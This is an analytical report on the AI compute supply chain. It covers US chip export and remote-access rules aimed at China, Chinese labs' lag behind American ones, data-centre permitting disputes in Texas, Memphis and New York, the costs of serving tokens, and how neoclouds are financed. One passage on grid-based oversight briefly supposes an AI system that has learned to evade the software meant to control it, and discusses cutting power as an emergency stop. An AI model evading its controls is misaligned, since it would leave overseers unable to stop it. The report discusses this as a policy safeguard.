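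To enforce this, BIS has made chip sellers responsible for finding out which companies a data centre serves and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knows about the Chinese use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also cover chips installed years ago if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for any advanced AI chips, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

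The rule still has gaps. It covers only foreign data centres, so a Chinese company could rent chips in the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to change this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users. An inspector would struggle to prove that ByteDance was using a cluster only for recommendations. BIS will also decide applications case by case and has published no criteria, so it could grant licences as freely as it did for the H200.

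The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS now claims that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, despite its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A data centre that challenged the rule could cite both the earlier advice and the request to Congress.

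### Who pays, and who supervises

The new rule costs the United States much less because compute is scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, replied that it would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had an interest in calming investors, but her reasoning is sound as long as demand exceeds supply. In a glut, Nvidia would lose sales and lobby harder against the rule.

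Other countries bear more of the cost of the controls. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) said investors there had become more selective since the new curbs. Malaysia has nonetheless cooperated with the US. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. The Malaysian government then told the country's data centre operators not to host or serve them.

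It is less clear whether Washington will enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will follow through, because a week later Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive while questions about diverted chips were unresolved. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares firm enforcement with trading chip access for Chinese concessions, and considers something in between most likely.

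Congress has begun to take some decisions about chip export controls away from the administration. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equals to China for at least 18 months, and contains provisions against renting them abroad. The White House added those provisions itself, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).
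- The Match Act would push allied countries to stop selling China restricted chipmaking equipment, first by negotiation and then by applying American rules to their companies.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate or keep track of exported chips.

The House has separately passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access whenever it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This authority would give the November rule a stronger legal basis.

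A House committee chairman published the H200 licensing records, and the Democrats who take over Congress in January have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration. This is far more supervision than any private supplier faces.

### Training: months behind, partly on American chips

Chinese labs train better models than their hardware suggests. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

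Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than China with the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a gap of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks. These figures are relevant because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

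To explain why the gap is so small, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American labs about 13 months ahead, as Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*. It says Chinese labs made up roughly half of that lead through distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a better one. If so, some of the compute that produced Chinese models' abilities was used by the American labs whose models they copied.

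The calculation is rough, because better training methods might explain some of the difference and the 16-fold ratio is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of the two countries' shares of the world's AI compute imply a gap closer to sevenfold, partly because Epoch AI counts all AI compute while the institute counts only training compute.

Chinese labs also still use a lot of American hardware. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia designed for the first version of the controls. More recently, Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, reported signs that four Chinese labs had used Blackwell chips for six of their leading models, according to ChinaTalk. The labs could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them. American accusers say Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, trained partly on restricted chips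 in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the claim entirely unfounded.

Training a large model without American chips is possible. In 2025 Huawei published a paper on Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model that it trained on 8,192 of its own Ascend processors. Huawei wanted to advertise those processors, but it also described the engineering in enough detail to make the claim credible. The paper shows that a large Ascend cluster can finish a long training run, but not that a lab could use one to keep up with the frontier. The Chinese labs closest to the frontier apparently prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

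The six-month gap thus reflects leaky controls, at a time when Chinese labs can rent Blackwells and copy American models' answers. It is weak evidence of how far behind they would be if they could do neither.

### Serving: the shortage users notice

A lab trains a model once but needs chips to serve every user, so a chip shortage should affect its services before its models' test scores. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its API for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity. In January 2026 Zhipu limited daily sales of its coding subscription after demand outgrew its computing resources.

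Chip shortages at Chinese labs are weaker evidence against critics of the controls than they seem, because a successful lab can run out of chips in any country. Anthropic rationed Claude in 2026 even though it faced no embargo. To recover, however, Anthropic could rent a whole data centre from SpaceX and relax its limits immediately, whereas a Chinese lab has to wait for domestic chips, rent capacity abroad or make its model use less compute.

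Cheaper models have helped Chinese AI providers a great deal. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, an article in Global Times, quotes the analyst Chen Jing, who credits Chinese developers with cutting API prices worldwide by about 90%. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but Chinese models are in fact cheap, which is surprising if the chips to run them are so scarce. One reason is that labs accept low prices to win users. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Another reason is that most of these companies publish their models, so hosts in other countries can run the models on chips the controls do not restrict.

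Chinese capacity is also growing quickly, though probably not quickly enough to catch up. The market research firm IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, projected growth of 87.9%, the figure in Global Times' headline. That is less than a doubling, while Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The two measures aren't identical, but the difference is large.

The controls have generally been looser on chips for serving models than on chips for training them. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory faster, and answering a user's request often depends more on memory speed. Allowing H20 exports therefore mainly helped Chinese companies run models they had already trained. The November rule, however, counts computing power regardless of how a Chinese company uses it, so it could also limit how many foreign customers Chinese providers can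 serve from South-East Asia.

### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls point to the difference in scale. Chinese labs have a fraction of the compute, serve fewer people and earn much less, and Huawei is nowhere near replacing Nvidia. Supporters argue that Chinese labs would fall further behind if Washington closed the gaps in the controls. Critics, most prominently Huang, argue that keeping American companies out hands the Chinese market to domestic rivals. Scarce compute also pushes labs to be more efficient, as DeepSeek showed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) partly attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to such constraints.

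Export controls can hold back Chinese AI providers now and still speed up China's domestic chip industry, because a ban hurts at once while an industry takes years to build. The critics' argument that controls make Chinese labs more efficient is weaker than their argument about substitution, because DeepSeek published its methods and American labs can use them too, on far more chips. Substitution is a more serious worry for anyone who wants to use compute as leverage, since each refusal to sell gives China another reason to make its own chips. Once China can make enough good chips and memory, the US will lose this leverage and won't regain it by changing the rules.

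The supporters' evidence also has a weakness, because Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer chips. But their spending may be low partly because they have no advanced chips to buy.

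The rental rule offers the best test so far of whether a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back. If BIS enforces it from February 2027, they will lose access to as much as a third of the compute they can use for frontier training. Their lag should lengthen by late 2027, once models trained under the rule come out. If it stays near six months, either compute was not what held them back or they have found another source. American labs are also trying to stop distillation, which could lengthen the lag too, so researchers would need to separate the two effects, perhaps by comparing labs that rented heavily with those that did not.

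Huawei's chip output as a share of Nvidia's is the main indicator of substitution. If the share stays below 4% while Nvidia keeps growing, the controls on equipment and memory are working. If it rises steadily, China is escaping those controls, though it might have built the same factories without them.

The H200s in Hong Kong, which equal about 13% of China's expected compute at the end of 2026, could help settle that last question. If Beijing let them in and Chinese companies then ordered fewer Huawei chips, that would show that the shortage of American hardware had been supporting Huawei's sales. But Beijing has refused them although Chinese labs badly need compute, which suggests it would now protect its chip industry even if Washington lifted the controls.

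## Power, land and local consent in Texas and Memphis

Export controls determine which countries can get AI chips. In the United States, where most of the chips end up, a cloud company can buy as many as it can afford. But it also needs a building and a power supply, which require permission from states, counties and towns. These governments, whose leaders answer to voters, have delayed many data centres, usually because of concerns about electricity bills, noise, water and air pollution rather than the behaviour of AI models.

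### Permission to build and to plug in

A developer typically needs four permissions, and often asks for tax relief as well.

| What the developer wants | Who decides | Recent experience |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The utility and the grid operator, under a state commission's rules | Texas stopped approving large data centres in August 2026 and had announced no restart by 28 November |
| Air permit, for gas turbines and other generators | Usually the state's environmental agency | Texas stopped issuing these to data centres for eight weeks |
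| Water permit, to keep dirt and chemicals from a building site out of rivers | Usually the state's environmental agency | SpaceXAI started building in Mississippi without one |
| Zoning approval | The town or county | East Fishkill, New York, has a three-year ban on data centres |
| Tax relief | State and local governments | New York's governor opposes any |

Developers cannot reliably predict how long it will take to get power, land or local consent. When Texas stopped approving data centre connections to the grid, National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) warned lenders that nobody knew how long the wait would be. Zoning can be quick where local rules already allow data centres, because officials have no separate decision to make. California's governor signed a law in September 2026 to end that shortcut by requiring at least an initial environmental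 study for every data centre in the state, whatever the zoning allows, according to Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* (2026).

Joining the queue for a grid connection is also expensive. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, covers connections of 75 megawatts or more. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that a developer must control the site, commit money and disclose whether it has made similar requests elsewhere in Texas before the grid operator will study its project. In July 2026 most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). At that rate, a site the size of Stargate's in Abilene would need $60 million.

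### The Texas pause

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state. By summer 2026 it had requests for 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90% of them from data centres. Record demand on its grid was about 91 gigawatts. Data centres alone had requested at least 14 times the power that Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need by late 2027, so most of these projects could not have been realistic.

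On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had previously welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and said none could move forward until it was complete. The same day, ERCOT stopped Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users. It also stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on. The order probably didn't apply to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid.

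*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what developers had to disclose about tax breaks, electricity, water, noise, light, traffic and ownership. Nothing on the list concerns which AI models a site would train or serve, or whether anyone had tested them.

On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and water permits, to stop approving data centres until ERCOT had finished the audit. The agency resumed approvals on 16 November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had collected the information on community impacts. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its base in south Texas.

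Some news reports took this to mean the whole freeze was over, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. A developer could therefore get permission to build a data centre but not to connect it.

The audit had produced no public conclusion by early December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that 95% of projects had answered the survey of more than 250 questions. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later. It had also asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but only six had said they were willing.

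ERCOT's preliminary sorting in September gives some idea of how many projects are serious. It conditionally placed 204 projects, with 66.4 gigawatts of demand, in the top tier for its Batch Zero study, and 158 projects, with 127.9 gigawatts, in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects, with 302.2 gigawatts. Demand in the top tier alone is more than twice Epoch AI's forecast for AI data centres nationwide, so ERCOT could reject most of the queue without denying the leading labs any capacity they would have used.

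The pause has probably done those labs little harm so far. Oracle had already delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, OpenAI's best-known site, by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running around 1 November, in the middle of the pause, though Oracle has not confirmed this (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*).

A longer pause may follow, because Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott in the November election, has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules. She takes office on 19 January.

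### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

SpaceXAI built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, faster than the local grid could supply it, and generated the rest of its power with as many as 35 gas turbines on the site. The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, said the turbines had no permits. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the company then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

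xAI again used turbines to power Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis, but put them about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that these turbines needed no air permit and could run for up to 12 months. The department considered them mobile and temporary because they would stay on trailers. It later gave some of them another five months because the permanent power plant was late.

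The number of turbines grew from at least 27 in April 2026 to 59 in July and 69 by October. The first 27 had a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. According to NAACP figures that no court has tested, the full plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year.

The NAACP sued in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens take polluters to court. SpaceXAI argued that its turbines were mobile sources, which do not need this kind of permit, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency had said the opposite in January. Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on 30 October and refused to dismiss the case. She did not decide whether the company had broken the law, and The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she had yet to rule on the NAACP's request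 to stop the turbines while the case continues.

In June the Justice Department sided with SpaceXAI and asked Brown to end the case, arguing that it threatened national security because the Pentagon used a version of Grok for intelligence and for choosing targets. By then Anthropic was renting part of Colossus 2, so the administration was defending the power supply of a data centre that served Anthropic. A few months earlier, Hegseth had tried to stop military contractors from doing business with the company.

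Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end a citizens' lawsuit on its own authority. She considered the government's national security concerns irrelevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On 30 November the government asked her for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

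Mississippi's regulator has not changed its position either. It said it was not a party to the case and that Brown's ruling did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

SpaceXAI may remove the turbines before the dispute is resolved. It says it will remove all 69 by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, for which Mississippi permitted 41 turbines in March 2026. If Brown has not ordered a shutdown by then, the NAACP could win only money and a precedent. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) puts the penalties the NAACP seeks at up to about €107,000 a day for each violation, or about €7 million a day if a court counted every turbine separately. SpaceX will earn roughly $100 million a day from Anthropic's lease once it has delivered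 all the capacity, so it could afford even the largest fine.

The fines for building without water permits are small compared with the $20 billion that SpaceXAI plans to invest in Southaven, Mississippi. State inspectors confirmed in July 2026 that the company had started work on about 30 acres there without the permits. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day, and the company told investors that the total might reach $6.1 million.

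An order to turn off the turbines would force SpaceXAI to find other power or shut down chips. Anthropic rents some of those chips, but it is not a party to the lawsuit and has no say in how SpaceXAI generates electricity. If those were shut down, Anthropic would lose capacity because of SpaceXAI's pollution, no matter how carefully it had tested Claude.

### How much local opposition has stopped

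The most widely quoted count of data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed comes from Data Center Watch, which describes itself as a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm. It has followed local disputes across the country since 2023.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | – | About $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
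| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called the first quarter's jump a structural shift rather than a passing spike. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports a second-quarter figure only about half as large by value, which weakens that claim. The second-quarter figure is still well above the 2025 quarterly average of $39 billion, so opposition has grown, though less steadily than the first quarter suggested.

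The totals probably overstate how much compute the country has lost. They include projects delayed six months by a zoning vote as well as those a town has rejected for good. A developer blocked in one town may build in another, and some of the projects might never have gone ahead anyway, as with much of the Texas queue.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a moratorium on data centres in May 2026, then imposed the first statewide one by executive order in July. It stops new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for a year while the state writes permanent rules. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that 30 applications were pending and that at least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium. Maine had come within one House vote of passing one earlier in the year.

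Voters supported Hochul's one-year moratorium in New York by two to one in an August poll, though only 2% of likely voters in another poll called data centres their most important issue. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, preferred the moratorium to a stricter bill that the legislature had passed, so its members probably did not expect the pause to hurt them much.

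A single town can stop a very large project. East Fishkill, north of New York City, passed its three-year moratorium in June after residents learned of a possible one-gigawatt data centre. One gigawatt is more than half the capacity OpenAI had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) describes the residents' worries about farmland, electricity bills and water, including the worries of a farmer whose aquifer had run dry before.

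Towns and counties can also lose in court. Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year ban on new data centres in rural areas, then rescinded it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026). Developers mostly argue that local officials lack the legal power to impose such bans, an argument that may not work against a state.

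### Why delay is easier than switching off

An outside check on AI labs must be accountable, and state and local governments meet that condition better than any of the labs' suppliers. Voters in Texas replaced their governor during the dispute, and anyone in East Fishkill can complain to the town board. But these governments' reasons for approving or blocking a data centre are unrelated to the lab's conduct. A town that rejects a data centre because of its water use would reject it even if the most careful lab proposed it, and would approve one from a reckless lab that recycled its water.

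Officials have much more power over new data centres than over existing ones. Once a site has its permits and its connection, they usually need a violation or an emergency before they can interfere. Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT tell large users with backup generators to take less power from the grid in an emergency, after it has tried nearly everything else. When a shortage forces utilities to disconnect customers, they must cut off non-critical large users connected since the end of 2025. These powers exist to prevent blackouts and would apply only while the shortage lasted. A data centre that switched to its own generators could keep its chips running throughout.

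Many developers can avoid the grid operator by generating their own power. The day after Abbott's order, lawyers were advising companies in a hurry to consider ways of starting without ERCOT's approval. Kern argues that the projects going ahead in Texas have their own power and a customer, and cites a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without using the grid.

An on-site gas plant needs an air permit, so the developer has to satisfy the environmental agency instead of the grid operator, and neighbours get a new reason to sue. Abbott's September order could have temporarily blocked this option. But within days, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas plants meant to supply data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved.

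Turbines are also scarce. The wait for some large ones is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA. SpaceX has begun making its own turbine blades to speed up production, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). A smaller developer could hardly do the same, so the shortage gives large companies another advantage.

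A project that has not started building can often move to another state more easily than it can generate its own power. A lab does not much care which state its chips are in, and some places want the business. Oracle's representatives say that Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from the Stargate site even after a tax abatement. They also promise 1,000 long-term jobs, although the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the site at about 100. A town that expects that much money will think hard before refusing, because the project may go to a neighbour instead.

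Local opposition would seriously limit the labs only if many states acted at the same time. This is most likely to begin in Texas, because so many developers want to build there. If Hinojosa imposes her moratorium and several of the 15 states considering one do the same, developers will have fewer alternatives and delays will accumulate.

### Using the grid to oversee AI

One proposal from the AI safety field would have energy regulators consider what AI systems do. The state would attach conditions to a large data centre's electricity supply. A developer would have to disclose its main customers, whether it planned to train or serve frontier models, and how it could shut the site down in an emergency. A specialist AI or security agency would check the answers, since grid engineers cannot judge whether a model is dangerous. Companies that met the conditions could get a faster connection or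 more reliable service, and the government could cut power to particular sites in a declared emergency.

Parts of this already exist for other purposes. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's utility, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency miners. It can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. It can also charge a customer more for the connection if it finds within five years that the customer requested power for another purpose but is using it for mining. A utility can therefore treat computing differently by purpose, although mining is much easier to recognise than the training of a dangerous model.

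The main argument for the proposal is that it would add a safeguard that fails for different reasons than the others. A smuggled chip still needs electricity, and cutting the power works even if an AI system has learned to evade the software meant to control it. The proposal's author presents it as a supplement to controls on chips and models and concedes many of the objections. Energy regulators may lack the legal authority and have other priorities. Companies could generate their own power, split their work across several sites or describe it as ordinary cloud computing. Governments could also misuse the information to monitor or censor people who use AI.

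Emergency power cuts are a poor way to stop one company's models. Colossus runs both SpaceXAI's own models and Anthropic's, so cutting its power to stop one company would stop the other too. Elsewhere, a building that runs AI models might also serve a hospital or a bank. A government would do better to order the operator of the servers to stop the model, and to cut the power only if the operator refuses or has lost control of its machines. The cut would then have to include the site's own generators.

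Disclosure is more promising, and the Texas audit is good evidence for it. The state had struggled to get data centres to report their water and power use until Abbott made answering a condition of connecting to the grid, after which 95% replied. Few had agreed by early December to let ERCOT publish their answers, but a regulator can learn who is using a site without publishing them. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* reports that ERCOT and the utility commission have already recommended a law that would make data centres register. The recommendation covers only water and electricity, but the legislature could add a question about which labs rent the chips.

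## Selling access to models: who can get hardware and who cannot

Once a data centre has permits and power, its owner must still decide who may use the chips. Five kinds of company sell access to AI models, and they get their hardware in very different ways.

| Seller | What it must secure | From whom | When supply tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, which owns chips and models | Chip production, memory, sites and power | TSMC, memory makers, utilities, local governments | Divides its chips between its own products and its cloud customers |
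| A lab that rents, such as Anthropic | Working capacity, and the credit to order it years ahead | Hyperscalers, SpaceX, neoclouds, leasing companies | Rations customers and pays more for short contracts |
| A hyperscaler that resells a lab's models, such as Amazon | The right to sell the model, and chips to run it | The lab, and chip designers | Chooses between serving the model, renting the chips out and using them itself |
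| A host of open-weight models | Chips only | Neoclouds and hyperscalers, unless it owns them | Pays higher rent while others sell the same model |
| An application, such as the coding tool Cursor | Access to somebody else's model | Labs, or companies that resell their models | Switches models, charges more or limits its users |

Google runs Gemini, its family of models, on its own hardware, so no outside cloud provider can cut it off. But in a shortage, every chip Google rents to Anthropic is one that Google DeepMind can't use.

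A lab that rents compute needs good credit because suppliers want multi-year commitments. Outside financing can help a lab meet them. According to Mint's *Explained*, Amazon will provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches an agreed level of computing capacity. A lab that has ordered too little can still rent at short notice, but this costs more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at a significantly higher cost than comparable capacity on its multi-year contracts. Anthropic named these purchases as the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell that quarter.

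Hyperscalers have the most comfortable position of the five. They keep a fee on each sale of Claude through their clouds. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If customers lose interest in Claude, they can sell them another model. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the hyperscalers can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models.

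Once a model's weights are public, a company can host it without the lab's permission, though some licences carry conditions. But any competitor can offer the same model, so hosts have to compete on price, speed and reliability. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by several months. Application developers can switch models by changing their software, but their suppliers may sell competing applications, as OpenAI does with Codex and Anthropic does with Claude Code.

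### What it costs to serve a million tokens

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, and hosts usually charge per million tokens. The hardware cost per million tokens is the hardware's hourly cost divided by the millions of tokens it serves in an hour.

Suppose a host rents eight chips at $4.08 an hour each, or $32.64 an hour in total, and together they can produce 10,000 tokens a second. That is 36 million tokens an hour if they never stop, and 21.6 million if customers keep them busy 60% of the time. At 60% use, a million tokens costs the host $1.51 in chip rental.

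| Illustrative case | Rent per chip per hour | Share of capacity used | Tokens served per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy host | $4.08 | 60% | 21.6 million | $1.51 |
| Quiet host | $4.08 | 20% | 7.2 million | $4.53 |
| Busy host with cheaper chips | $2.76 | 60% | 21.6 million | $1.02 |

Cheap chips cut a host's cost per token by about a third, but a host with too few customers pays three times as much per token as a busy one. Such a host would have to rent chips at $1.36 an hour to match the busy host's cost. If the market price for this model were $2 per million tokens, a host renting chips at $4.08 an hour would need to use about 45% of its capacity to cover the rent, before paying staff.

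The speed of 10,000 tokens a second is an assumption, but a plausible one. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its servers, with eight H800 chips, generated about 14,800 tokens a second on average. At that speed the busy host's cost falls to $1.02 even at the higher rent. (Reading a user's request is much faster than writing the answer, so real prices distinguish between the two.)

A small host would struggle to match DeepSeek's speed, because DeepSeek got it by spreading the model across 18 servers, or 144 chips, and answering many users at once. A company with one server can't do this. A larger host therefore gets more tokens from each chip, and it also pays less per chip if it can order in bulk.

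Steady demand is harder to get. Customers of an office tool mostly work in the daytime, but the host also pays for the chips at night. It can look for customers in other time zones or sell night hours at a discount for work that isn't urgent. Unlike a pure host, a lab can also use idle chips for research. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people were using its models.

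This is why a company that could run an open-weight model on its own servers often pays a host instead. Unless it can keep the servers busy, it has the same problem as a host with little traffic. It may still prefer its own servers for privacy, or so that nobody can cut off its access.

Long contracts for chips put small new hosts at a disadvantage in both gluts and shortages, even though the model they want to sell is free. In a glut, a host that has to pay for its chips anyway gains by selling idle capacity at any price above the cost of the extra electricity, so prices can fall below what a newcomer needs to survive. In a shortage, established companies keep paying the rents they agreed to earlier, while newcomers pay the current price.

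### How Nvidia influences who becomes a neocloud

To start a neocloud, a company needs chips, a building with power, a customer and a loan, and each is hard to get without the others. Lenders want a signed customer contract, the customer wants to know when the chips will arrive, and the landlord wants a tenant who will still be paying in 15 years.

Nvidia can solve several of these problems for a company it favors. When orders exceed supply, it decides whose to fill first, and a neocloud that gets its chips early can sell capacity that its competitors don't yet have. Nvidia also invests in neoclouds, including Nscale and Lambda, and sometimes guarantees their income. In September 2025 it agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave's lenders could then rely partly on Nvidia's credit.

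In 2026 Nvidia also became involved in data centre leases and debt. At the end of August, Anthropic signed a contract worth about $35 billion with Lambda for capacity in a Texas data centre that Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is developing. Nvidia reportedly holds the lease on the building, according to *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (w.media, 2026). Two months later, *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of Nscale's debt for a data centre that would serve Anthropic.

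The probable reason for this generosity is that Nvidia wants neoclouds to survive as customers that aren't also trying to replace it. Google and Amazon would rather use chips of their own design, whereas most neoclouds have built their business on Nvidia hardware.

The support also makes it harder for Nvidia to withhold chips. If it cut off a neocloud whose debt it had guaranteed, it would lose a customer and might have to repay the neocloud's lenders. Nvidia's influence is therefore strongest before it makes a commitment, when it can still refuse a company chips, money or a guarantee. Nobody outside Nvidia reviews those decisions, and a company that never started is unlikely to appear in any count of refusals.

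Other rich companies can play the same part. Google provided a financial backstop when Fluidstack, another neocloud, signed a $7 billion, 15-year lease with Hut 8 in Louisiana for capacity that supports Anthropic, according to The Block's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2 billion data center lease* (2026). Forkast describes a $1.3 billion letter of credit from the bank J.P. Morgan for Volta, a seven-month-old start-up, which lets Volta's business partners rely on the bank's promise to pay instead of the start-up's. New suppliers seem to need a guarantor more than anything else, and few companies are rich enough to be one.

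### Contracts without money behind them

In October 2026, an investor quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* called the infrastructure companies "the biggest guaranteed winners" of the AI boom, since most of Anthropic's commitments to them are take-or-pay or non-cancellable. But they earn that money only if they can build what they have sold, and by November two neoclouds with very large Anthropic contracts were having trouble doing so.

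Nscale, a British company founded in 2024, signed agreements on 25 August to supply Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of computing from its Monarch campus in West Virginia. Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi* reports the costs given in Nscale's prospectus of 12 November. The first building and its electrical equipment will cost $10 billion to $10.5 billion, of which Nscale had spent about $1 billion by the end of September. The chips and other computing equipment will cost $21 billion to $22 billion. Nscale therefore still had to raise about $30 billion.

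Nscale took in $307.5 million of revenue in the first nine months of the year and lost $1.69 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt and a bigger bet*, reports that Nscale told investors it would need more capital to fund its business. It had no binding commitments for any of the financing that the Anthropic contract requires, according to the filing, which Sen quotes in *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract*. In September, by contrast, Nscale had said that it had enough money for at least 12 months.

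Nscale nonetheless ordered the Nvidia chips before it had the money, partly because of the contract. The contract may excuse some delays during an industry-wide chip shortage, but only if Nscale placed binding orders within an agreed period. Nscale would have lost this protection if it had waited for a lender. It also feared higher prices and penalties for lateness. Nscale can no longer postpone, reduce or cancel some of those orders. Anthropic has more freedom, because the contract divides the project into four batches and may let Anthropic drop any batch that arrives too late.

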